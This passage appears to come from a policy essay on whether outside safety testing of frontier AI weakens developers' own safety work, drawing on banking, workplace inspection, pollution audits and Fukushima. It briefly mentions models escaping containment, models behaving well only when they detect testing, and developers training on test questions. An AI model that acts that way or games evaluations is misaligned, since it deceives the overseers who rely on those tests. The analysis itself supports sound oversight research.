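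A better tester may not help, because the developer tries less as the tester improves. The tester has to catch more than 75% of the flaws the developer misses before fewer escape than with no tester.

In practice, the developer usually suffers some loss, F, when an outside tester finds a flaw, because it may have to retrain the model, postpone the launch or explain the flaw to its board. A missed flaw now means a loss of F if the tester finds it and L if nobody does, so the developer chooses p = (qF + (1 − q)L)/k.

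| Share of missed flaws the tester catches | Cost to the developer of an outside finding | Flaws the developer catches | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tester | – | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | Nothing | 40% | 30% |
| 75% | Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | Half as much as an escaped flaw | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | As much as an escaped flaw | 80% | 10% |
| 50% | A quarter more than an escaped flaw (F/k = 1) | 90% | 5% |

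The developer searches less if a flaw caught by the tester harms it less than an escaped flaw, and more if a caught flaw harms it more. But less searching does not always mean more danger. For example, if the tester catches half of the flaws the developer misses, and a caught flaw harms the developer more than half as much as an escaped one, fewer flaws escape than with no tester, even if the developer searches less.

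The effect also depends on how careful the developer was to begin with. If L/k is 0.4, the developer alone catches 40% of flaws and 60% escape. If a tester catches half of what the developer misses, at no cost to the developer, the developer's own catch rate falls to 20%, but only 40% of flaws escape. In this calculation, any tester improves safety if the developer alone would have caught fewer than half of the flaws. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when METR and Redwood Research began their exercise there, so their arrival could hardly have weakened that monitoring.

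### Where the calculation could go wrong

The calculation treats the two checks as independent, so q stays the same however hard the developer searches. In practice, the developer's staff and outside testers may use similar methods and overlook the same flaws. A tester who can find half of all flaws may then find far fewer than half of those the developer missed. If the developer stops doing the easy tests, the tester could instead find more than half, because the tester will catch many of the obvious flaws that are left.

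The developer also has to know how good the tester is. Suppose it believes the tester will catch 75% of the flaws it misses, when the true figure is 50%. If the developer loses nothing when the tester finds a flaw, it catches only 20% of flaws itself and 40% escape both, twice as many as with no tester.

A clean outside test may also protect the developer from blame when a flaw escapes. Suppose the developer loses as much from a flaw the tester finds as it used to lose from an escaped flaw, but now loses only half as much from an escaped flaw, because customers and courts accept that it had an expert test the model. If the tester catches half of the flaws the developer misses, the developer catches 60% and 20% escape, so the protection from blame has cancelled the whole benefit of the test.

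The published cases suggest that a frontier developer loses little when an external tester catches a flaw. OpenAI, for example, fixed the weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent without giving up a launch. A flaw that escapes testing can hurt the developer much more, as OpenAI discovered after its models broke into Hugging Face. With losses like these, external testing would tend to reduce internal effort. However, L includes only the developer's own losses, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Unless the law makes the developer pay for that harm, it will search too little for flaws even if no outsider ever tests its models.

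### Checking in pairs

The calculation assumes that a firm deliberately weighs costs, but people may also try less without deciding to. Psychologists call it social loafing when someone puts less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether this happens when a machine has already checked the work.

Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. One group worked alone. The other group saw red marks on the pictures and believed they came from an industrial robot that had inspected the boards first. The marks were correct for the first 240 boards. In the last 80, they left out five of the 24 defects.

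Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. But both groups spent about the same time on each picture and looked at about the same share of it. The researchers could measure this because each picture was sharp only in a small square around the mouse. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and her co-authors think the students who followed the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw.

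They had expected those students to search less, and came up with this explanation after the experiment. The result also rests on five defects and a small group of students who lost nothing by missing one. Cymek and colleagues describe another experiment, by Onnasch and Panayotidis in 2020, in which people who filled gift bags with a human or robot partner did no worse than when they worked alone.

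If the explanation is right, crowding out could be hard to see in a company's records. A safety team might run every planned test and log the usual hours, but read the results less critically because AISI will test the same model. The board would learn more if someone occasionally planted a known weakness and counted how often the team found it, as drug companies did with weak samples.

The students who relaxed checked second and could see what the first checker had found, whereas a frontier developer is usually the first checker, testing its model before outsiders do. Evidence about first checkers is more reassuring. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports experiments in which two people inspected simulated mammograms one after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's results, neither put in less effort or found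 fewer targets than someone working alone.

The same paper describes earlier experiments in which the second checker did loaf, but only after seeing the results of a highly reliable first checker. Even then, the pair did better than one person. Pairs may not always have this advantage. A 2018 paper by Cymek on people who monitored an automated system together is subtitled "four eyes don't see more than two, if everyone turns a blind eye". Cymek and colleagues cite it as evidence of loafing in teams of two.

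For frontier AI, this suggests that the outside tester may be more likely than the developer to relax. METR's pre-launch assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on Anthropic's own benchmark scores and answers, so METR was in a similar position to the student looking at the robot's marks. A developer becomes the second checker when its managers read an outside report before making their final decision. As a precaution, each side could write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. But this would limit discussion between them, and regular discussion helped AISI and OpenAI improve the safeguards on ChatGPT Agent.

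Cymek and her co-authors also say that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their partner performs well and when their work duplicates the partner's. Government tests of cyber and biological misuse overlap with developers' own tests, and a developer has good reason to think that AISI's staff are competent. But it is usually clear which side found a flaw. That could even produce rivalry, since people sometimes work harder when others can compare their results, and a safety team may not want AISI to report a weakness that the team should have found itself.

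### Fines, prices and distrust

In the calculation, raising the penalty for being caught always makes the developer more careful. An experiment with parents found the opposite. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. The fine was worth less than $3, and parents paid 1,400 shekels a month for each child.

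Late arrivals at those six centres rose from an average of eight a week to about 16 during the weeks with the fine. The centres then dropped the fine, and the average over the last four weeks was almost 19. Nothing comparable happened at the four centres that never had a fine.

The best-known explanation, described by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, is that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the parents learned. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude the child. The small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents remembered this after the fine was removed, which would explain why they kept coming late.

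A frontier developer could learn something similar from a mild response to an outside finding. Before its first serious disagreement with AISI, it might fear that ignoring the institute would lead to a new law or a public scandal. If it launches anyway and nothing happens, it and its competitors learn that the consequences are minor. The industry may have learned this from the launch that a peer complained about in the Lords in June 2026. On this account, a weak penalty can be worse than leaving the consequences uncertain, and removing it later may not restore the earlier caution.

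But Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late. A large company also has lawyers who estimate its legal risks in advance, so it probably has less to learn from a small penalty than a parent does. And the parents' lateness was a minor discourtesy, whereas a developer that misses a flaw may lose customers and face lawsuits whatever the tester does.

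Outside control can also discourage people who would otherwise have done more than the minimum. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Falk and Kosfeld describe a laboratory game in which one player chose how much to do for another at their own expense. The other player could first impose a small minimum or leave the choice free. Most players did less when a minimum was imposed, and most of those who did less said they took the requirement as a sign of distrust.

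This could happen to a safety researcher who took the job out of concern about the technology and now spends much of the week filling in forms for an auditor. It seems less likely to affect how much a company spends on safety, since executives set budgets with competitors and investors in mind. Also, in the game, the person who benefited from the player's generosity set the minimum. A law that applies to every developer is much less of a personal insult. OpenAI and Anthropic invited their embedded evaluators, which should make resentment even less likely.

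### When more guards mean less security

Companies that are worried about a danger often respond by adding people to watch for it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error.** A new part of a system can bring in a fault that disables the rest. An extra guard might be working with the attackers.
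- **Social shirking.** Each guard does less because the others are there.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take more risks.

In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the designer Don Norman recommended Sagan's paper and wrote that many attempts to improve safety and security weaken the systems they are meant to protect.

Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with a single guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one alert guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards have an 84% chance of stopping it, but four have only a 76% chance, five do worse than one, and six have no chance.

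Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that this result depends on an assumption for which nobody had published data. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the group's chance of success rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, success becomes almost certain as guards are added. Bunn thought these versions were more plausible because many sites worldwide employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that a group of six guards is useless.

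Extra guards may also make each guard more effective. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run away from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues. Likewise, a safety team that expects to lose every argument about a launch date may stop objecting, and might start again if outside experts supported it.

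Bunn recommended using mock attacks to test how guard forces of different sizes perform. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* instead used a computer simulation of a simplified security system. In the simulation, common-mode errors could make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking made the system less efficient. Like Sagan's example, the simulation can show what follows from its assumptions but not how real guards behave.

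For any particular risk, most frontier developers have one internal team and perhaps one or two outside testers, which puts them near the start of Sagan's curve. Even on Sagan's pessimistic numbers, a second checker helps. OpenAI now has four embedded evaluators, but they mostly examine different subjects, so each has less reason than guards at the same gate to leave the work to the others.

Common-mode errors seem a more serious problem for AI. If a model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested, the developer and the outside tester may both conclude that it is safe. A shared playbook makes their results easier to compare but may give them the same blind spots. Outside testers can also introduce new faults, as Irregular did when it misconfigured the test from which Meta's model reached the internet.

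### Random inspections in California

The experiments with students and parents involved people with little at stake. Workplace safety offers better evidence about firms, because California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some inspections at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. All were in dangerous industries.

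The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than the comparison group (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%) and 26% lower injury costs. Inspections did not detectably reduce employment or sales or put firms out of business.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the study used injury counts from workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller records, which can make it look as though an inspection caused more accidents. Similarly, an AI developer that extends its monitoring after outside criticism will probably report more misbehaviour by its models, even if they misbehave less.

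The reduction in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. An inspector who came once could not have been catching hazards throughout that time, so the firms must have changed something. Levine suggests that they may have fixed a violation, learned from the inspector or become more aware of safety. The lasting reduction counts against Robens's view that inspection makes employers careless. But it doesn't show that the firms kept working harder, because a new guard on a machine can prevent injuries for years without further effort.

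The uninspected firms also knew that an inspector might come, so the trial measured the effect of an actual visit. It cannot show how carefully employers would have behaved in a state with no inspectors. If the inspection system as a whole had made every firm in California somewhat complacent, it would have affected both groups equally, and comparing them would not have revealed the effect.

The firms were also very different from a frontier developer. Each had a single site, with 34 employees on average, and an inspector may have been the first safety expert to visit some of them in years. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ specialists, who are less likely to learn something basic from a visitor. Cal/OSHA also enforced existing rules, whereas AISI can only recommend a repair. The result applies best to work that a developer has neglected, such as monitoring its own AI agents, where an outsider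 may point out something simple that nobody had been responsible for.

Levine also warned Congress about judging a voluntary safety programme by its members' records. The federal safety agency had advertised that firms in its Voluntary Protection Programs had far fewer injuries than others in their industries, but a firm needed a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Members would therefore have looked safe even if the programme had no effect. Developers that invite outside evaluators may similarly be the ones that are already more careful, in which case comparing them with developers that refuse would exaggerate the effect of the evaluations.

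### Honest auditors in Gujarat

An outside check gives a firm little reason to improve if the checker hides bad results. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

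The old one worked very badly. A thorough audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000, which suggests that some auditors never took the required measurements. When the researchers had other technicians measure the same pollution, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. According to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did.

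The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of the work.
3. Independent technicians repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

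False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better people can't alone explain the improvement. Pollution at the plants under the new system also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, though a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14.

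The plants' response fits the calculation about F and L quite well. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if the penalties from an honest report would cost them more than reducing the pollution. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it kept its harshest penalties for plants that far exceeded the limits. Those plants made most of the reductions. Plants with small violations changed little, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly.

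More frequent checks achieved much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a related experiment in which the same regulator doubled its rate of inspection at randomly chosen plants. The trial covered 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers had required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, and they suspect these visits were poorly targeted. A frontier developer might likewise pay little attention to extra rounds of routine tests if none is likely to find anything that would delay a launch.

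The Gujarat reforms are a useful model for laws that require AI audits. Under a law like Illinois', it would matter who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether anyone repeats part of the auditor's work. But paying AI evaluators from a central fund would not make them independent unless the law also guaranteed them access to the company's systems, because even unpaid evaluators need the company's permission to see them.

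An auditor in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit, and another technician could measure the same chimney a few days later. Neither check is possible for the chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe. The plants also had a good idea of how much they polluted and how to reduce it, so honest audits gave them a reason to deal with a problem they already knew about. A frontier developer has to look for dangers nobody has found yet. If it stops looking, an honest auditor can report that, but may not be able to find what the developer would have found.

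## Banks before and after the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, several of the world's largest banks held tens of billions of dollars of mortgage securities that outside agencies had rated as very safe, and did little to find out what was in them. A common explanation is that compliance had replaced judgement, and that bankers who kept within their limits, met the capital rules and bought highly rated securities no longer asked how much they could lose.

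*Changing banking for good* (2013), the final report of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, whose members came from both Houses, applied this explanation to the three lines model. The commission concluded that the model had given British banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred, that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money, and that banks followed the procedures without using much judgement. According to Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), when the Lords debated the commission's reports, Lord Turnbull quoted a description of one bank as acting "within the letter of the law but not within its spirit" and added that most other banks were much the same.

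The commission had also investigated HBOS, a large British lender that Lloyds rescued in the autumn of 2008. Bad loans in its corporate division alone cost about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011. HBOS formally had all three lines, but its central risk team ranked well below the lending divisions, and successive heads of risk had little experience of risk management. The commission also blamed the supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, for neglecting the quality of HBOS's loans while it spent much of 2004 to 2007 checking whether the bank's models met the new Basel II capital rules. In 2015 the regulators published a second official inquiry, which found that the Authority had assigned too few people to large banks and trusted their managers too much.

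HBOS therefore only partly supports the complaint about false security. The bank's managers could point to a risk function and a supervisor, but the supervisor was relying on the managers. Each side had some reason to think the other was checking the loans. But the managers may also have wanted to lend as much as they could, in which case they would have done so under any system that let them.

### How a rating replaced a question at UBS

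The Swiss bank UBS left a more detailed record. It wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgage and consumer debt in 2007 and the first half of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, made it investigate itself, and UBS published a summary of the findings for shareholders in April 2008. The commission also conducted its own interviews and inquiries, and its report *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's account of the causes.

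About half of the loss came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools bonds, many of them backed by home loans to borrowers with poor credit, and sells claims on the pool in slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses and the top slice, called super senior, takes the last. Rating agencies gave super senior slices AAA, the same top grade as the safest governments and companies. But if house prices fell across the country, the bonds tended to fail together, and losses could quickly wipe out the lower slices.

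UBS went from a sensible precaution to a $50 billion holding that its leaders could not see:

1. In late 2002 or early 2003, UBS's credit staff lowered their internal rating of Japan. The desk that invested the bank's spare cash had to sell Japanese government bonds but kept the same income target. It proposed American asset-backed securities as a replacement, on condition that they had a rating of AA or AAA and were easy to sell. Varma (2008), in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, quotes this part of the shareholder report.
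2. A different desk, in New York, built CDOs and sold the lower slices. Investors showed little interest in the super senior slices because they paid so little, so the desk kept them. It also bought $20.8 billion of them from other firms.
3. UBS measured market risk mainly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a bank is likely to lose over a short period, based on past price movements. Risk controllers used the AAA rating to choose which past prices to feed into the calculation. Those prices had been calm for five years, so even a large holding added little to the estimate.
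4. The desk bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses on many of its positions. Past prices suggested that this would be enough, so it treated them as fully hedged. Salmon, in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, called the result "the arbitrage that wasn't".
5. Reports to senior managers left out hedged positions, so most of the holding disappeared from them. Under international practice, the bank also needed very little capital against securities with such a high rating and low VaR.
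6. Neither the desk nor the risk controllers regularly examined the home loans underneath. UBS's systems did not record the borrowers' credit scores or the year of the loans.
7. Senior managers asked about the American housing market in September 2006, and the investment bankers assured them that all was well. The chairman and chief executive first saw the bank's full exposure on 6 August 2007, according to The Economist's *Wealth Mismanagement* (2008).

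On a $1 billion holding, 3% protection would have covered the first $30 million of losses. If the holding lost a fifth of its value, UBS would have lost the other $170 million. Anyone who asked what would happen in a nationwide housing slump could have done this sum. UBS ran stress tests, but staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

UBS kept working on risk. Its systems produced a lot of information, its committees met, and it repeatedly refused its investment bank's requests to take more risk in other businesses. One team of UBS analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But the risk measures all started from the same rating, and later controls did not catch the error. Internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO could lose value much more suddenly than a AAA-rated bond. The committee asked for an in-depth analysis,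 which arrived after the crisis had begun.

UBS's managers treated an outside assessment as sufficient. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks just for a bigger bonus. They believed UBS's risk controls were strong and that the bank was protected.

But UBS's reliance on ratings is less clearly a case of compliance. The rating agencies were private companies, and no rule required UBS to believe them. The capital rules made highly rated securities cheap to hold, which gave the bank an incentive to accept the ratings but did not stop it from looking further. UBS also had a reason to prefer this explanation, since misplaced trust is less embarrassing than greed, and the regulator that confirmed the explanation had also missed the problem.

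### Banks that made their own assessments

One bank's losses can't show whether reliance on ratings caused them, because other banks may have relied on ratings just as much and lost less. The most useful comparison is in the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). For this report, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007.

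The firms that fared better in 2007 had doubted the agencies' credit ratings of complex securities before the crisis began. They had hired people who could assess the underlying loans, and used those assessments to value their holdings. Once markets froze, they were more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth. Some had identified the main risks by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still cheap.

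The firms that did worse often lacked valuation models of their own and sometimes "relied too passively on external views of credit risk". Some assumed that super senior slices would be as stable as AAA-rated company bonds, and kept valuing the slices at or near full price after the underlying mortgages had visibly deteriorated.

All eleven firms had entered the crisis in fairly sound condition, generally with much more capital than the rules required. The regulatory minimum was therefore a poor guide to which were in danger.

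The supervisors were struck that the firms that relied on ratings already had sophisticated methods for judging credit risk in other parts of their business. A general lack of skill or money therefore can't explain why these firms did little careful work where they had an agency's opinion. Ratings may not have been the cause, since CDOs were also newer, more complicated and growing faster than ordinary lending. The most informative comparison for AI would be similar, between subjects that outsiders test and subjects they don't.

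The evidence has serious limits. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that its review covered only eleven firms, relied on supervisors' judgement and was completed before the turmoil ended. The report does not name the firms or give figures for ranking them. The supervisors also knew which firms had lost money when they asked about risk management, and it is easy to find fault with a firm that has just lost billions. Firms that doubted the ratings may also have been more cautious in general.

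### Stronger risk departments and smaller losses

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli made a more systematic comparison in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They used public filings to score the strength of the risk department at more than seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid more relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included someone with banking experience.

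Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008, and their profits and share prices held up better. They also had less tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how badly a bank's shares did on its worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with high scores in one year tended to have lower tail risk and higher returns on assets the next year.

These results suggest that the standing of the risk department matters, as the British commission thought. A cautious board might both promote its chief risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the promotion would not have caused the smaller losses. Following banks over many years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The Senior Supervisors Group found that risk staff at the worse performers among its eleven firms had less contact with the people running the business, but that independence was not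 the issue.

Neither comparison measured whether outside supervision had weakened the risk departments. They do show that banks with stronger internal risk work lost less under much the same rules, and crowding out would endanger that benefit. The scores would be easy to adapt to frontier developers. An outsider could ask whether the head of safety sits with the top executives, what that person earns compared with the head of research, and how often the board's safety committee meets. A developer whose head of safety lost rank after government testing began would be worth examining more closely.

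### Pay, competition and weak supervision

UBS's bankers had other reasons not to look closely at the mortgages. The bank admitted that its pay system gave employees "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", as Lanka Business Online reported. The CDO desk could also borrow very cheaply from the rest of the bank, because UBS charged all its businesses the same rate. A super senior slice paid little more than that rate, so the desk could earn a large profit only by holding an enormous amount. If UBS had charged more to fund securities it might be unable to sell, much of this business would have made no financial sense, whatever the securities' rating.

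Competition pushed in the same direction. UBS had publicly promised to make its investment bank a market leader, and it trailed its competitors in bond trading. Some of those competitors began to cut back on mortgage securities in the third quarter of 2006, while UBS went on expanding. The Senior Supervisors Group found that other firms with large unexpected losses had also typically been under pressure to grow quickly or defend a leading position.

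Supervisors were also too lenient. GAO's *Financial Regulation*, a review by the US Congress's audit agency, looked at examination records for a limited number of institutions. Before the crisis, regulators had found numerous weaknesses in risk management, including poor oversight by senior managers. They did not press hard for fixes, partly because the firms looked financially strong and had promised to improve. On this evidence, supervisors letting known problems continue was more of a problem than bankers leaving risk to supervisors.

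These explanations don't exclude reliance on ratings, and UBS did not try to estimate how much each had contributed. An AAA rating let a trader expand a position without an argument, because it kept the position out of the measures that would have triggered one. The UBS cash desk could not have bought the securities without a high rating. But a bank with different pay and less ambition might have held much less, even with the same ratings. A frontier developer racing to release its next model is more like UBS than like a bank content with its place in the market, so a reassuring outside test might do more harm in frontier AI than in a calmer industry.

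### Supervisory stress tests

After the crisis, American regulators began running their own tests on large banks. These tests are the closest parallel in finance to a government test of an AI model. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses them to check whether banks could keep lending in a severe recession. They cover American banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026).

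The Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices and other measures. Each bank gives the Federal Reserve detailed data about its loans and investments. The Federal Reserve runs the data through its own models to estimate the bank's income and losses over the next nine quarters. It then calculates how far the bank's capital ratio would fall. This ratio is the shareholders' money available to absorb losses as a share of the bank's assets, with the assets weighted by risk.

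The size of that fall helps to set how much capital the bank must hold. Suppose a bank's ratio drops from 12% to 9% at the worst point of the imaginary recession, a fall of 3 percentage points. If a year of planned dividends comes to another 0.5 points, the bank's stress capital buffer is 3.5%. The bank must hold this on top of the ordinary minimum of 4.5% and any other buffers. The stress capital buffer can't be less than 2.5%.

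A bank that can predict its stress test result has an incentive to buy assets that look safer in the supervisor's models than they are, much as UBS bought large amounts of securities that looked nearly riskless in its own VaR model. It also has an incentive to replace its own models with copies of the supervisor's, since a bank whose forecast matches the official one has less to explain. If many banks copied the supervisor's models, they would all miss whatever the supervisor missed. Til Schuermann, a consultant who had worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave a similar warning in 2013. The Federal Reserve shared the worry, and for years it published only outlines of its models.

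There seems to be no good direct study of how far banks copy the Federal Reserve's stress test models, partly because banks keep their own models secret. The indirect evidence is about whether banks can predict or game the tests. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, 2016) found that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. A bank could therefore have guessed its next result fairly well from its last one without seeing the models, and a test that keeps producing similar results is unlikely to reveal a new danger.

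In European stress tests, banks run the supervisor's scenarios through their own models. In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 rounds and found that the banks that stood to lose most from the change in scenarios also made the model changes that reduced projected losses most. This is evidence that banks adjust their risk work to a test, but not evidence of copying. The American design prevents banks from lowering their projected losses this way because the Federal Reserve uses its own models.

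American supervisors also used to check the quality of banks' own planning, so a bank that had merely learned to pass the official test could still fail. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan for dividends and share buybacks, although the bank had enough capital in the official test. It objected that Citigroup could not reliably estimate its own losses and income across its worldwide business. The Federal Reserve has since stopped rejecting plans on such grounds, so the published result now depends much more on the projected capital figures.

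The Federal Reserve is now also giving up most of the secrecy around its stress tests. In December 2024 it announced that it would revise the tests, and banking groups sued that month for a greater say in them. In October 2025 it asked the public to comment on its models, how it designs scenarios and the scenarios for 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2025). According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, it then kept banks' existing capital buffers in place through 2027 so that new ones could be based on models that reflected the comments.

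The Federal Reserve (2026) made the main changes final on 30 September. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the vote was 6–1 and that the public will now be able to comment on scenarios and models every year. Starting in 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing their overall level much.

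Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the changes, thought they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient, according to 鲍's Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who now works for the campaign group Better Markets, called the tests an increasingly hollow exercise. He wants supervisors to use them flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, not to set capital requirements. Banking groups replied that openness would make the tests more accurate and let banks plan more carefully. Every large bank had passed the tests earlier in the year, and the banks then paid shareholders record sums.

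Both sides have a reasonable case. Publishing a model lets outsiders find mistakes in it, and a bank should not have to hold billions in extra capital because of an error it can't see. But publication also lets banks search for assets whose risk the model underestimates. No bank will have a buffer based on the new process before 2028, so evidence about which effect is larger is some years away.

This choice is harder for AI testers, because a developer that has a government's test questions could train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well without being safer. AISI can share its methods and the faults it finds while keeping some questions secret. The Federal Reserve's two-year averaging would be useless for AI, because a developer may replace a model several times in that period.

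### Measuring losses in AI

Banks measure losses in money, and they usually find out within months or years whether an estimate was right. This allowed the Senior Supervisors Group to identify, soon after the market downturn began, which of its eleven firms had done well. Frontier developers have no settled measure of loss, because nobody knows how to convert a score on a hacking or biology test into a probability of catastrophe or a number of victims.

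UBS could put an AAA rating straight into a formula, and the danger disappeared from its reports. AISI gives no such grade, so someone at the developer has to decide what its findings mean. That would make it harder for the developer to repeat UBS's mistake in quite the same form. But if a developer used outside testers' results directly to set the safeguard levels in its safety framework, a mistaken result could get past the company's controls as the rating got past UBS's.

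Careful internal work is harder to recognise at an AI developer than at a bank. A bank that doubted a rating could sell a few of the bonds and see what price they fetched. A safety team that doubts a reassuring test has no market price to check it against, and if it persuades the company to delay a release, it may never learn whether the delay prevented any harm. The company's managers know the cost of the delay but have no measured loss to compare it with. Bank risk officers had a similar problem in 2006, when borrowers were still paying their mortgages, but by the following year they knew whether they were right.

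An American bank that does poorly on the Federal Reserve's stress test must hold more capital, so it has a strong reason to tailor its business to the test. AI developers have much less reason to do the same for AISI's voluntary tests. That would change if a law required a model to pass a test before release. Developers might then prepare for the test and do less of their other risk work.

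## TEPCO and the regulatory minimum before Fukushima

Nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator before they may run a plant. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) needed a government permit for its Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the permit was based on an assumed maximum tsunami height. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a far higher tsunami that flooded the site. Nearly all the safety equipment failed, and the cores of three reactors melted.

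Three years before the 2011 tsunami, TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave about as high might strike the plant. The company knew of a danger well beyond what the rules required it to prepare for, so the case is a good test of whether companies treat a regulatory minimum as the most they need to do.

### The 15.7-metre estimate

When TEPCO applied for its permit in 1966, it planned for the highest tsunami on record in the area, a 3.122-metre wave from Chile in 1960. Government guidelines of 1970 asked operators to plan for the worst natural conditions that past records predicted. Planning for the Chilean wave met those guidelines, and the figure in the permit never changed, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). The records covered only about 400 years, but nuclear designers generally ignored a danger only if they expected it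 less than once in a million years.

TEPCO raised its assumed tsunami height once, after the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants in February 2002. The method gave 5.4 to 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, and TEPCO raised pumps and made buildings watertight. But TEPCO had assumed that no large tsunami could start in the ocean trench off Fukushima, because there was no record of one. In July 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench, including the part off Fukushima. TEPCO could easily see that this would mean a higher wave, but it left the question to the Society, which was about to start work on a new method.

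In 2006 TEPCO sent an observer to a study group on flooding run by the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters then worked out what higher waves would do to one of the reactors and what might protect it. TEPCO later admitted that some of these ideas were good, but it had not considered them seriously because it trusted the Society's method to be cautious enough.

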